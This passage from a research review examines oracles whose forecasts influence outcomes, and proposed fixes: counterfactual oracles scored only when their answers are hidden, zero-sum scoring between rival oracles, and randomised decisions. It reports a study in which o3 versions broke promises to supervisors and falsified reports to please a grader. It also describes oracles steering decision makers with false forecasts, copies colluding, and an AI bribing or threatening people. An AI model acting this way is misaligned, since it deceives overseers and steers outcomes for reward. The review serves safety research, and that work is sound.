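Cooperation also appeared without a population of learners. In three of five runs of Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each choice, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because it tended to repeat its choices, it mostly cooperated right after cooperating, when rewards were higher whatever it chose next. Its estimate for cooperating therefore included some of the benefit of the previous choice. A live forecaster that gives similar forecasts day after day might get credit for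 its influence on outcomes in the same way, even if its developers score each forecast separately.

In both tests, Krueger and colleagues reduced steering to nearly the level of ordinary training by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. The benefit of a learner's influence then went to the next learner to arrive there. The main exception was a population of ten with copying at every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

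The remedy failed in a simulated news service, where a recommender learned to predict which type of article each user would click. Showing a user an article increased that type of user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but both the audience and its interests changed faster. Usually only one type of user was left after a few hundred steps.

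Some of that extra change could have come from faster learning, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Those with population-based training changed the audience more than the others did above 60% accuracy, and less below it. The researchers built the influence on users into the simulation, so it doesn't measure how easily real readers change. It does show that developers can't rule out steering from the accuracy score alone, because the score was the same with and without population-based training.

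### How developers train language models to forecast

Developers have mostly trained language-model forecasters on questions whose answers are already known. They take questions from prediction markets or write them from news reports, withhold later news from the model, and reward it for giving high probabilities to what happened. This training does not reward the model for influencing events, because the events took place before it made its forecasts.

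People then use the trained models on open questions, where a prediction can influence the outcome. Even with the same questions and scoring rule, whether training rewards that influence depends on how developers use the questions after they resolve. If they put a question to a new model and score its new answer, that answer gets no credit for influence. If they instead reinforce the original answer according to the score it earned in public, they also reward any influence that improved its score.

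No study appears to have measured how much published forecasts from language models change the outcomes they predict. A researcher could publish forecasts for a random half of a set of similar questions, withhold the rest and compare the outcomes. For events with a probability of about 10%, detecting a shift of one percentage point at two standard errors would take about 7,200 questions in each half. Small effects could therefore go unnoticed for a long time, especially for elections or wars, which are few and very different from one another.

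### Evidence that models learn to pursue their score

The main concern with a forecaster trained only on resolved questions is how it generalises. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues studied a related problem in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They asked whether language models trained by reinforcement learning do what they believe will be rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores their answers, even when users or developers want something else.

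The researchers trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader preferred one style of computer code and users preferred another, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then measured how far each copy's code followed the grader's preference. In other versions of the test, the grader's preferences conflicted with those of OpenAI's leadership or with fictional European laws.

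They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at successive stages of a training run without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more strongly with the grader. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

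The model was also willing to deceive when tested this way. In one task, it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish the job only by using it. When, according to the documents, the grader rewarded finishing and the leadership wanted honesty, a late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time. With the preferences reversed, it did so 9% of the time. An early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

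This makes the generalisation problem more plausible for forecasters, but it is indirect evidence. The tasks involved coding and honesty, and the model only had to choose between two courses of action it already knew. To steer an event, a forecaster would also have to predict how people would react to each possible forecast and expect someone to score its answer, perhaps months later. Højmark and colleagues stress that a model may pursue rewards in one setting and not in another, so results from coding may not carry over to forecasting.

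Other researchers are studying why such habits spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. As the types of task multiply, a habit that works in only one of them helps less, while working out what earns reward can help in all of them. A forecaster trained on many subjects, or a general model that also makes forecasts, might therefore be more likely to become reward-seeking than one trained only on traffic.

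A trait can also spread without being rewarded itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulated a simple system with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. Traits that tended to accompany good responses became more common, although they did not affect the reward, and traits that tended to accompany bad responses became rarer.

For the bank forecaster, habitually lowering a 10% forecast to 9% worsens the score on past events by only 0.0002 points. Training on those events would therefore discourage the habit only weakly, and it could spread if it happened to accompany a more useful one. On live events, where training can reward the effect of a forecast, the same habit improves the score by 0.0060 points, about 30 times as much. This is an extrapolation, since neither the simulation nor the simplified model involved forecasts that people act on.

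Developers could test a forecaster more directly by adapting the method of Højmark and colleagues. They would give two copies of it the same information about how people respond to forecasts, but lead only one to believe that its answers will be scored. An honest forecaster would give the same probabilities in both cases, but one that pursued a better score would change its answers when it expected to be scored. For a bank run, for example, it would report probabilities closer to 0 or 100%.

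## Scoring an oracle only when nobody sees its answer

A forecast cannot affect an event if nobody reads it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) base a training method on this fact in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They call the resulting system a counterfactual oracle because it learns to forecast what would happen if nobody saw the forecast.

### Why influence earns nothing

Each question to the oracle starts a new episode. After the oracle answers, a random draw determines whether people see the answer. In most episodes they do, and the oracle gets no reward, however accurate the answer was. In a few, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically.

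Let h be the probability that the system hides the answer, o the answer and F the quantity in question, such as a company's profit. If the score is −(F − o)², a proper scoring rule for numbers, the expected reward is

h × E[−(F − o)² | hidden] + (1 − h) × 0,

which equals

−h × [(E[F | hidden] − o)² + Var(F | hidden)].

The newspaper's oracle in the bank-run example could reduce the second term, the penalty for unpredictability, by changing what depositors did. Here nobody has read the answer, so the variance is the same whatever the oracle reports. The oracle can reduce only the first term, which it does best by reporting E[F | hidden], the expected outcome given that nobody reads the answer. The value of h affects how quickly the oracle learns, but not which answer is best.

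*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams, Part I* (2019) considers oracles asked about share prices and bankruptcies, and finds that if an oracle is scored only when nobody sees its answer, it cannot influence the world when it has a reason to. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Armstrong (2019) adds that the method works for a plain predictor with no reward function.

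Suppose the bank in the earlier example has a 20% chance of a run if the newspaper prints nothing. A counterfactual oracle reports 20%. Once readers see this, the true probability falls to 15.8%. The forecast still influences depositors and is slightly wrong, but the oracle did not choose it for its influence. An oracle rewarded for accuracy after publication would have announced that a run was certain.

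The random draw that decides which answers stay hidden has to be independent of the question. If the newspaper hid only its forecasts about small banks, the oracle would learn only about small banks. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes the design as ordinary training on a random sample of live questions, with the sample drawn after the model has answered. A model that cannot predict the draw has no basis for answering differently when people will read the answer.

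The derivation also treats each episode separately. But an answer that people read today could make tomorrow's outcomes more predictable, including some used to score the system's answers in hidden episodes. Training that scores each answer separately does not directly reward this effect, but copying the models that score best over many episodes could, as happened in the experiments with population-based training.

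### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. It received the name of one company and had to predict its profit. When the system hid the forecast, the companies earned 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 25. When it published the forecast, investors and customers reacted, and the company earned

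0.7 × (its profit without a forecast) + 0.6 × (the forecast).

The network learned only from hidden episodes, and its squared error fell to zero in those but not in public ones. A company that would earn 6 without a forecast gets a forecast of 6 and then earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. Every published forecast is too low by the same proportion, except for the company that earns nothing. If all the companies come up equally often, the formula implies that the squared error in public episodes settles at about 19, with an average shortfall of 3.75.

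The consistent forecast for the company that would earn 6 without a forecast is 10.5, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Retraining on published results would move the forecast toward 10.5 through 7.8, 8.88 and 9.53. An investor who relied on 10.5 would have the right figure, but 4.5 of that profit would exist only because of the forecast.

The experiment confirms the derivation in a case where the answer was easy to learn. It does not test whether the design prevents steering, because the network never had a reward that steering could increase. The experiment also did not include a version of the network trained on public episodes for comparison.

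### A warning and a travel time

In the two-road example, the counterfactual forecast is 6 minutes, and publishing it causes drivers to overreact when s = 40. To remove the oracle's incentive to steer outcomes, the design gives up the accuracy after publication that the traffic engineers sought with a consistent forecast.

In medicine, the counterfactual forecast can be the better one. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors treat patients more intensively when a risk score is higher, the score could settle at 30%. Doctors would then give a milder treatment than the untreated risk calls for, and the patient's risk would stay at 30%. The score would be correct, but the patient would be worse off than if doctors had seen the untreated risk of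 50%.

For the alternative, suppose each percentage point on the score lowers the patient's true risk by two-thirds of a point, down to a minimum of 10%. A score of 50% then leaves a risk of 16.7%.

| Case | Forecast if nobody reads it | Outcome once people read that forecast | Consistent forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 6 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| Two roads, s = 20 | 6 min | 2.4 min | 3.75 min |
| Two roads, s = 40 | 6 min | −1.2 min | 2.73 min |
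| Patient | 50% | 16.7% | 30% |

The patient's score of 50% is wrong by 33 points once doctors have acted on it, and that error is the benefit of the warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) makes the same point about future risks, where the most useful predictions are those that people then prevent from coming true. A driver choosing a road, however, cannot remove the jam and wants to know how long each road will take after everyone else has heard the same broadcast.

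A counterfactual forecast describes what happens without an intervention, so it suits a reader deciding whether to intervene. A reader who has to plan around the outcome is better served by a consistent forecast.

An oracle can answer some questions usefully without either kind of accuracy. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if giving an answer does not change which answer is best. If the oracle published forecasts for all 26 companies, each would earn 1.3 times its original profit, so an investor could still identify the most profitable one. The question of which of the two roads is slower is top answer preserving when s = 20 but not when s = 40.

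A traffic service could also use the counterfactual forecast and s to calculate the consistent forecast, and publish that instead. The oracle would then supply only the size of the incident, and a formula that people can inspect would account for the drivers' response. This requires a good estimate of s, which the hidden episodes do not provide.

### What it costs to hide answers

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a method similar to hidden episodes for real patients. Their main example is a score for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Aspirin lowers the risk but has slight risks too, so doctors give it mainly to women with high scores. If researchers later retrain the score on all patients, the warning signs of pre-eclampsia will look less dangerous than they are, because aspirin will have prevented some cases. Researchers would instead give no score to a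 random group of patients, treat them according to the best practice available without one, and retrain the score on that group's results.

The women in this group are more likely to miss out on aspirin they need. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that this looks ethically doubtful, but argue that the alternatives are often worse, because an inaccurate score harms everyone who gets one. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the total harm from a well-chosen group grows no faster than the population to the power of two-thirds. At that rate, a population eight times as large has four times the total harm, or half the harm per patient.

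A traffic service would have to withhold its forecast from the whole town at once, but on the two roads this would delay drivers only slightly. With s = 40, a morning without the forecast of 6 delays each driver by about 55 seconds on average, so withholding it one morning in 20 adds under 3 seconds a day.

Hiding a warning of a bank failure or an epidemic could do far more harm than the training is worth, and the people in charge might refuse to do it. But if they always publish the answers to the most serious questions, those answers are never scored. If the oracle can distinguish these questions from the rest, its training doesn't reward it for answering them well, and users have to hope that what it learned on less serious questions carries over.

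Rare events make this harder. A service that makes 100 forecasts a year and hides 5% of them scores five. If each event has a 2% chance of happening, one will happen in a hidden episode about every ten years. Hiding more answers would speed up learning but leave fewer for people to use. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest asking many questions in the same hidden episode and adding up the scores, which helps if the questions are similar. Records of past events also provide data, but they become less useful as the world changes.

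An automatic system must also be able to score the outcome without anyone having read the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle can learn to answer this only if someone tests the treatment in the hidden episodes. People may see the question and arrange the test, as long as they do not see the answer.

### Several oracles and one question

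When the system hides an answer, its users may be tempted to ask another oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this, because the first oracle would then learn to predict what happens when people read the second one's answer.

Separate organisations could cause the same problem without intending to. Suppose two newspapers each run a counterfactual oracle on the company that would earn 6, and each hides its forecast in a random 10% of episodes. When the first newspaper hides its forecast, the second still publishes one nine times in ten. If both oracles settle on the same forecast, o, it has to satisfy

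o = 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × (4.2 + 0.6o),

which gives 9.52. The forecast has moved most of the way from 6 to the consistent forecast of 10.5, although each newspaper followed the design correctly.

A commenter under *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* raised this possibility and noted that the oracles could avoid it by sharing one random draw. Both newspapers would then hide their forecasts in the same episodes, and both oracles would learn to report 6. Competing firms would have to agree to this and trust each other to keep to it. The more widely people use AI forecasts, the harder it becomes to find an episode in which nobody has read one.

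### Hiding the answer only in the oracle's model

Holtman avoids having to hide real answers by moving the hidden episodes into the oracle's planning. The oracle learns a model of the world from experience, then builds a second version in which people always see a blank screen. It works out which answer would be most accurate in that imagined world and displays it in the real one. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) had already drawn the original counterfactual oracle design as two linked worlds, where the reward depends only on the one in which nobody reads the answer.

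In Holtman's version, real users always get their answer, so the oracle must predict how people behave in front of a blank screen without any record of such a case. On the two roads, the gap that follows a published forecast depends on both the incident and the drivers' response, whereas a single morning with the forecast hidden would show the size of the incident directly.

Holtman suggests using episodes in which people asked the oracle about something else. A morning when the oracle answered only a question about the weather in another country is nearly as useful for learning about local traffic as a morning when its screen was blank. This would work less well for a service that answers the same question every day. Holtman also notes that occasionally hiding the answer as an experiment can provide the missing data.

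A simpler approach is to ask the oracle for the probability of an event given that its answer will be deleted immediately. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes such questions, but warns about assumptions that contradict the training data. A conditional probability is the chance that the event and the condition both occur, divided by the chance of the condition. If the model assigns zero probability to deletion, this becomes zero divided by zero, and training cannot favour one answer over another. Actually deleting some answers would keep the question meaningful.

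### Answers that allow for being read

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual answer "describes the wrong world" as soon as someone reads it. People consult an oracle because they intend to act on its answer. The objection is decisive for travel times but weaker for the patient, whose doctor needs to know what would happen without treatment in order to prevent it.

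Researchers at LawZero, which is developing a predictor called the Scientist AI, want its answers to account for their own effects without rewarding the predictor for those effects. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, propose training it on questions of the form "what would the probability be if you answered q?", for many values of q. For the company, the answers would give the response function, 4.2 + 0.6q. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, leave the choice of a consistent forecast to a separate program with written rules that outsiders can audit. For the bank, a rule that favours the least harmful consistent forecast would select 10%.

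Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to these questions is an open problem. Each episode shows only what followed from the one forecast that people read. Hidden episodes are better in this respect because they provide direct evidence about the only case the oracle has to predict.

Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range, so that it doesn't have to choose among consistent forecasts. If a higher forecast leads to a higher outcome, and people told a range react as they would to some number within it, the range runs from the counterfactual forecast to the consistent forecast that repeated questioning would reach if it started there. The range is 6 to 10.5 for the company, and 10% to 20% for the bank with a 20% chance of a run when nobody sees a forecast.

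This result does not apply to traffic, where a higher forecast leads to a lower outcome. Heitzig's general rule still applies. Under it, the oracle reports the smallest range that contains the counterfactual forecast and every outcome that could follow from a forecast within the range. With s = 20 the range is 2.4 to 6 minutes, which is enough to identify the slower road. With s = 40 it is −9 to 16.8 minutes, the same extremes that the daily broadcasts reached. That range is useless to a driver, whereas the single consistent forecast of 2.73 minutes would be correct.

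## Asking competing oracles what each decision would lead to

A counterfactual oracle covers only one case, but a decision maker usually wants to know what each possible action would lead to. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks a lane, and a traffic controller can divert vehicles in two ways, using signals and barriers that drivers must obey. The controller asks an oracle to forecast the delay under each plan and keeps the answers private.

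The forecasts can then affect traffic only through the controller's choice of plan, so once the controller has chosen, the delay doesn't depend on what the oracle forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct conditional forecast always exists if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision. They also prove that no weaker condition guarantees one if we know only which variables can affect which.

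In Hudson's hospital example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No single forecast can be right, because any forecast up to 70% leaves the risk at 90%, and any higher forecast leads to extra care, which cuts the risk to 20%. But the pair of conditional forecasts, 90% without extra care and 20% with it, is correct whatever the doctors do.

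### A reward for lying about the rejected plan

Only the forecast for the plan that the controller carries out can be checked against what happens. An example by the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm (2010), which Hudson retells, shows how an oracle can exploit this. To apply it to the diversion plans, suppose the jam has a 50% chance of clearing by nine o'clock under plan 1 and a 25% chance under plan 2. The controller chooses whichever plan looks better, and the logarithmic rule scores the forecast for that plan.

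| Forecast for plan 1 | Forecast for plan 2 | Plan taken | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 25% (honest) | 1 | −0.693 |
| 20% (false) | 25% (honest) | 2 | −0.562 |

As with the falsely announced highway jam, the oracle gains by steering the controller to the more predictable option, and nobody tests its false forecast for the other option. In the hospital, the oracle would do best to forecast a 90% death rate without extra care and an even higher rate with it. The doctors would then withhold the care, and 90% of these patients would die, as forecast.

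A scoring rule is symmetric if it treats all outcomes alike, as the quadratic and logarithmic rules do. Othman and Sandholm proved that if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best, no symmetric rule for a single oracle can guarantee both that the best action is chosen and that the oracle forecasts its outcome honestly.

### Scoring each oracle against the others

Hudson's remedy is to ask two or more oracles and score them against each other. Let s be an ordinary strictly proper scoring rule, and let pᵢ be oracle i's forecast for the plan that the controller takes. With n oracles,

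score of oracle i = s(pᵢ) − (1/(n − 1)) × Σ s(pⱼ), summed over the other oracles j.

With two oracles, each one's score is its own ordinary score minus its rival's, so the two results always add up to zero. How predictable a plan is affects both ordinary scores equally, so the effect cancels and neither oracle has a reason to make events more or less predictable.

The controller also needs a rule for when the oracles disagree. In Hudson's main version, it uses the more favourable of the two forecasts for each plan, then chooses the plan whose forecast is best. The table shows the expected scores if both oracles honestly forecast 25% for plan 2.

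| Oracle X on plan 1 | Oracle Y on plan 1 | Plan taken | X's score | Y's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 50% | 1 | −0.223 | 0.223 |
| 20% | 20% | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In an equilibrium, neither oracle can gain by changing its forecasts while the other keeps its own the same. The last row, where both oracles understate plan 1, is not an equilibrium because either oracle can gain 0.223 by switching to the truth.

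Hudson's proof generalises this. An oracle can always score zero by copying its rival, so in equilibrium neither scores less than zero. Since their scores add up to zero, both must score exactly zero. If some plan looks better than the best plan really is, the controller will take an overrated plan, and the oracle with the more favourable forecast for it must have exaggerated. The other oracle could forecast that plan honestly without changing the decision. It would then outscore the exaggerator and get more than zero, so the situation can't be an equilibrium.

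If one oracle instead underrates the best plan, its rival could forecast that plan honestly. The controller would then take the plan, and the honest oracle would again score more than zero. In equilibrium, therefore, both oracles are honest about the best plan and the controller takes it.

A controller who doesn't want to ignore the gloomier forecast every time can average the two oracles' forecasts instead. Hudson proves that this also works if the controller judges plans by their expected benefit. He proves that, among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, so developers are unlikely to get the right incentives by accident.

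Forecasts for rejected plans are not guaranteed to be honest. In the example, the forecasts for plan 2 could settle anywhere from about 8% to 50% under the logarithmic rule. If one oracle went below 8%, its rival could forecast just over 50%, which would get plan 2 chosen and still be a smaller error under that rule than the first oracle's. Under the quadratic rule, even a forecast of 0% could persist. The controller therefore learns which plan is best, but not necessarily how much worse the other one is.

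A long list of plans is less of a problem. The controller can split the list in half, ask the oracles what would follow from continuing the search in each half, keep the half with the better predicted outcome, and repeat until one plan is left. With 1,024 plans, this takes ten comparisons.

### Experiments with small networks

Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities of the outcomes. The simulated decision maker had random preferences and favoured the actions that looked best, but gave every action some chance of being chosen. Hudson deliberately let training adjust the forecasts for their effect on the decision, so that training would reward manipulation.

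A model trained without a rival became the most accurate about the actions the decision maker took. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's benefit levelled off early. The problem reinforced itself, because the worse the model's forecast for an action became, the more training pushed it to steer the decision maker away from that action. With zero-sum scoring, both overall accuracy and the decision maker's benefit kept rising.

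Hudson used two versions of zero-sum scoring. In the first, the model competed against a copy of itself that made identical forecasts, and training updated the model while holding the copy fixed. The effect of shifting the decision is multiplied by the difference between the two scores, which is zero because the forecasts are identical, so only the reward for accuracy remains. The second version used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from one model.

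A second experiment started with a model that had already learned to manipulate. Training against an identical copy reduced the manipulation about as well as ordinary training that ignored the forecast's effect on the decision. The dropout version reduced it faster and further, and its advantage over ordinary training was statistically significant. Hudson suggests that small differences between the forecasts help, because the more accurate forecaster gains if the decision maker takes the action the forecasters disagree about.

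These results support the theory in a setting built to match it, but the main runs did not include the hardest case, in which the decision maker never tries the rejected actions. Hudson also ran a check that ruled out all actions with below-median expected benefit, and found no major change. The results are presented as graphs. Neither experiment involved language models or real events.

Boeken and colleagues have since proved, more generally, that ordinary scoring rules cannot guarantee an honest forecast, even for the chosen action, if the decision maker could react to forecasts in any way. They cite Hudson's competition as one way around this. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), a paper on rewarding honest advice, lists zero-sum scoring, randomised decisions and several other methods as interchangeable parts of a larger scheme.

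### Random decisions and shares in the result

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, keep ordinary scoring but make the decision partly random, and divide the score by the probability of the action taken. If the controller takes the better-looking plan 95% of the time and the other plan 5% of the time, the oracle's score for the unlikely plan is multiplied by 20, which exactly offsets its rarity. An honest oracle then expects −0.693 − 0.562 = −1.255, whichever plan the controller favours. An oracle that instead forecasts 20% for plan 1 expects −1.479.

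Chen and colleagues prove that a rule of this kind can strictly reward honesty about every action only if every action has some chance of being taken. As the smallest of these chances approaches zero, the decision maker's worst-case loss on payments to the experts grows without limit. As with hidden episodes, someone must occasionally act against their own judgement. That may be tolerable when choosing between two diversion plans, but a hospital could hardly withhold treatment at random to get honest forecasts. Zero-sum scoring is less demanding, because Hudson proves that the decision maker can randomise among only the acceptable actions and still get honest forecasts for them.

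Another approach is to let the oracle choose the action and share in the benefit. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, describes a firm that gives or sells an adviser shares in its project. If an oracle holds a share that pays $1 when the jam clears by nine, it expects 50 cents under plan 1 and 25 cents under plan 2, so it recommends plan 1. If the controller sells it these shares at gradually rising prices, it will stop buying at 50 cents, which reveals its forecast of a 50% chance.

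Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if a rule never rewards a bad recommendation, it can strictly reward honesty about the recommended action's expected benefit, but not about other details, such as how much the result might vary. Boeken and colleagues avoid this limit when the decision maker knows the smallest difference in benefit between any two actions. Here the difference is 25 cents, so the controller could add a bonus of up to 20 cents for accuracy without making plan 2 more attractive to the oracle.

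Hudson objects that shares require the decision maker to put a value on outcomes, which is often hard. If people report the value afterwards, an AI could profit by bribing or threatening them. This is a serious problem for a powerful system with broad influence, but in route guidance the outcome can be measured easily in minutes of delay. Shares also have the advantage that the controller has to value only the outcome that occurs, whereas zero-sum scoring requires comparing the full range of possible outcomes under every plan.

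### Oracles that know different things

Hudson's proof assumes all the oracles know the true probabilities. Suppose oracle X knows them, but Y believes the jam has a 40% chance of clearing under plan 1 and a 45% chance under plan 2. If X is honest, the controller takes plan 1, and X beats Y by 0.020 on average. If X instead forecasts 30% for plan 1, the controller takes plan 2 because of Y's mistaken 45%. X's honest forecast of 25% for that plan then beats Y's by 0.086 on average. X gains by steering the controller to the plan Y misjudges more, even though that plan is worse.

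*Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, a longer account of Hudson's project, suggests using copies of one model, which would know the same things. It also suggests that models of similar ability might have beliefs similar enough that manipulation would not be worthwhile, but says this probably would not hold for very powerful models.

The researchers spent much of the project looking for a rule that works when each oracle has private information, and they now doubt that one exists. One difficulty is that the controller's choice of plan reveals something about the other oracle's forecast. An oracle would therefore do best to forecast what will happen given that the controller has chosen the plan, which may differ from what it believes about the plan beforehand. If the oracles could see each other's forecasts and revise their own, their beliefs might converge, but an oracle could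 mislead its rival early on and benefit later.

### Collusion

Copies of one model may find it easier to collude. If X and Y both forecast 20% for plan 1, the controller takes plan 2 and each oracle scores zero, the same as if both were honest. Oracles that care only about their scores gain nothing by colluding this way, but oracles that prefer plan 2 for some other reason can get it chosen without lowering their scores.

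The arrangement is unstable if each oracle treats the other's forecast as fixed, because either could gain 0.223 by telling the truth. An oracle that expects its copy to do whatever it does would not expect that gain, since both would switch together and score zero. Hudson calls it an open problem to ensure that models keep treating the other forecast as outside their control.

Zero-sum scoring removes the stake in the decision that the accuracy reward creates, but not any stake that an oracle already has. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for experts who have such a stake of their own.

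### Forecasts that reach people directly

The method also requires that the oracles influence events only through the decision named in the question. A commenter on Hudson's account gives the example of a forecaster who bets on one election candidate and then bribes the leading candidate to drop out. The forecaster gains because rival forecasters did not foresee this. Even an oracle that only makes forecasts can influence events somewhat if the question is vague. In Hudson's example, a diner asks about restaurants without saying what they would order, so a forecast that they won't enjoy the meal could lead them to pick a cheap dish.

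With a public traffic broadcast, there is no single decision to ask about, because each driver chooses a road separately. An oracle could correctly forecast 26 minutes on road A and 20 on road B if 500 drivers take A, or 23.8 and 21.1 minutes if 391 do. But no driver can choose how many others take A. A driver needs to know which case will occur, and that depends on how everyone else responds to the same broadcast. This brings back the original problem of finding a forecast that stays correct once drivers respond to it.

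The service could treat the choice of message as the decision. The oracles would forecast for the controller the gap that would follow each possible message, and the controller would choose which message to broadcast. With s = 40, for example, they would forecast a gap of −1.2 minutes after a message of 6. The forecasts would have to stay private, because drivers who saw them would respond to more than the message. The controller would still have to choose between the consistent message and one that makes trips shorter.

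Hudson's account offers a weaker remedy for forecasts that go straight to the public. The first oracle publishes its forecast. The second oracle sees it and makes its own, which stays hidden until the outcome is known, and the two forecasts are scored against each other. On the two roads, if the first oracle published 6, the second would forecast −1.2 and win. The first can avoid losing only by publishing 2.73.

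In the bank example, an oracle that announced that a run was certain would score about 0.006 worse than its rival on average under the quadratic rule, because the rival would forecast the true probability of 94.6%. The first oracle would instead publish one of the three consistent forecasts, and would have no reason to prefer a predictable outcome. Unlike the error-only penalty of Boeken and colleagues, competition works for a single event, because the rival's forecast replaces results from many similar banks. But the oracles might still settle on 90%, because both would score zero whether or not the bank survived.
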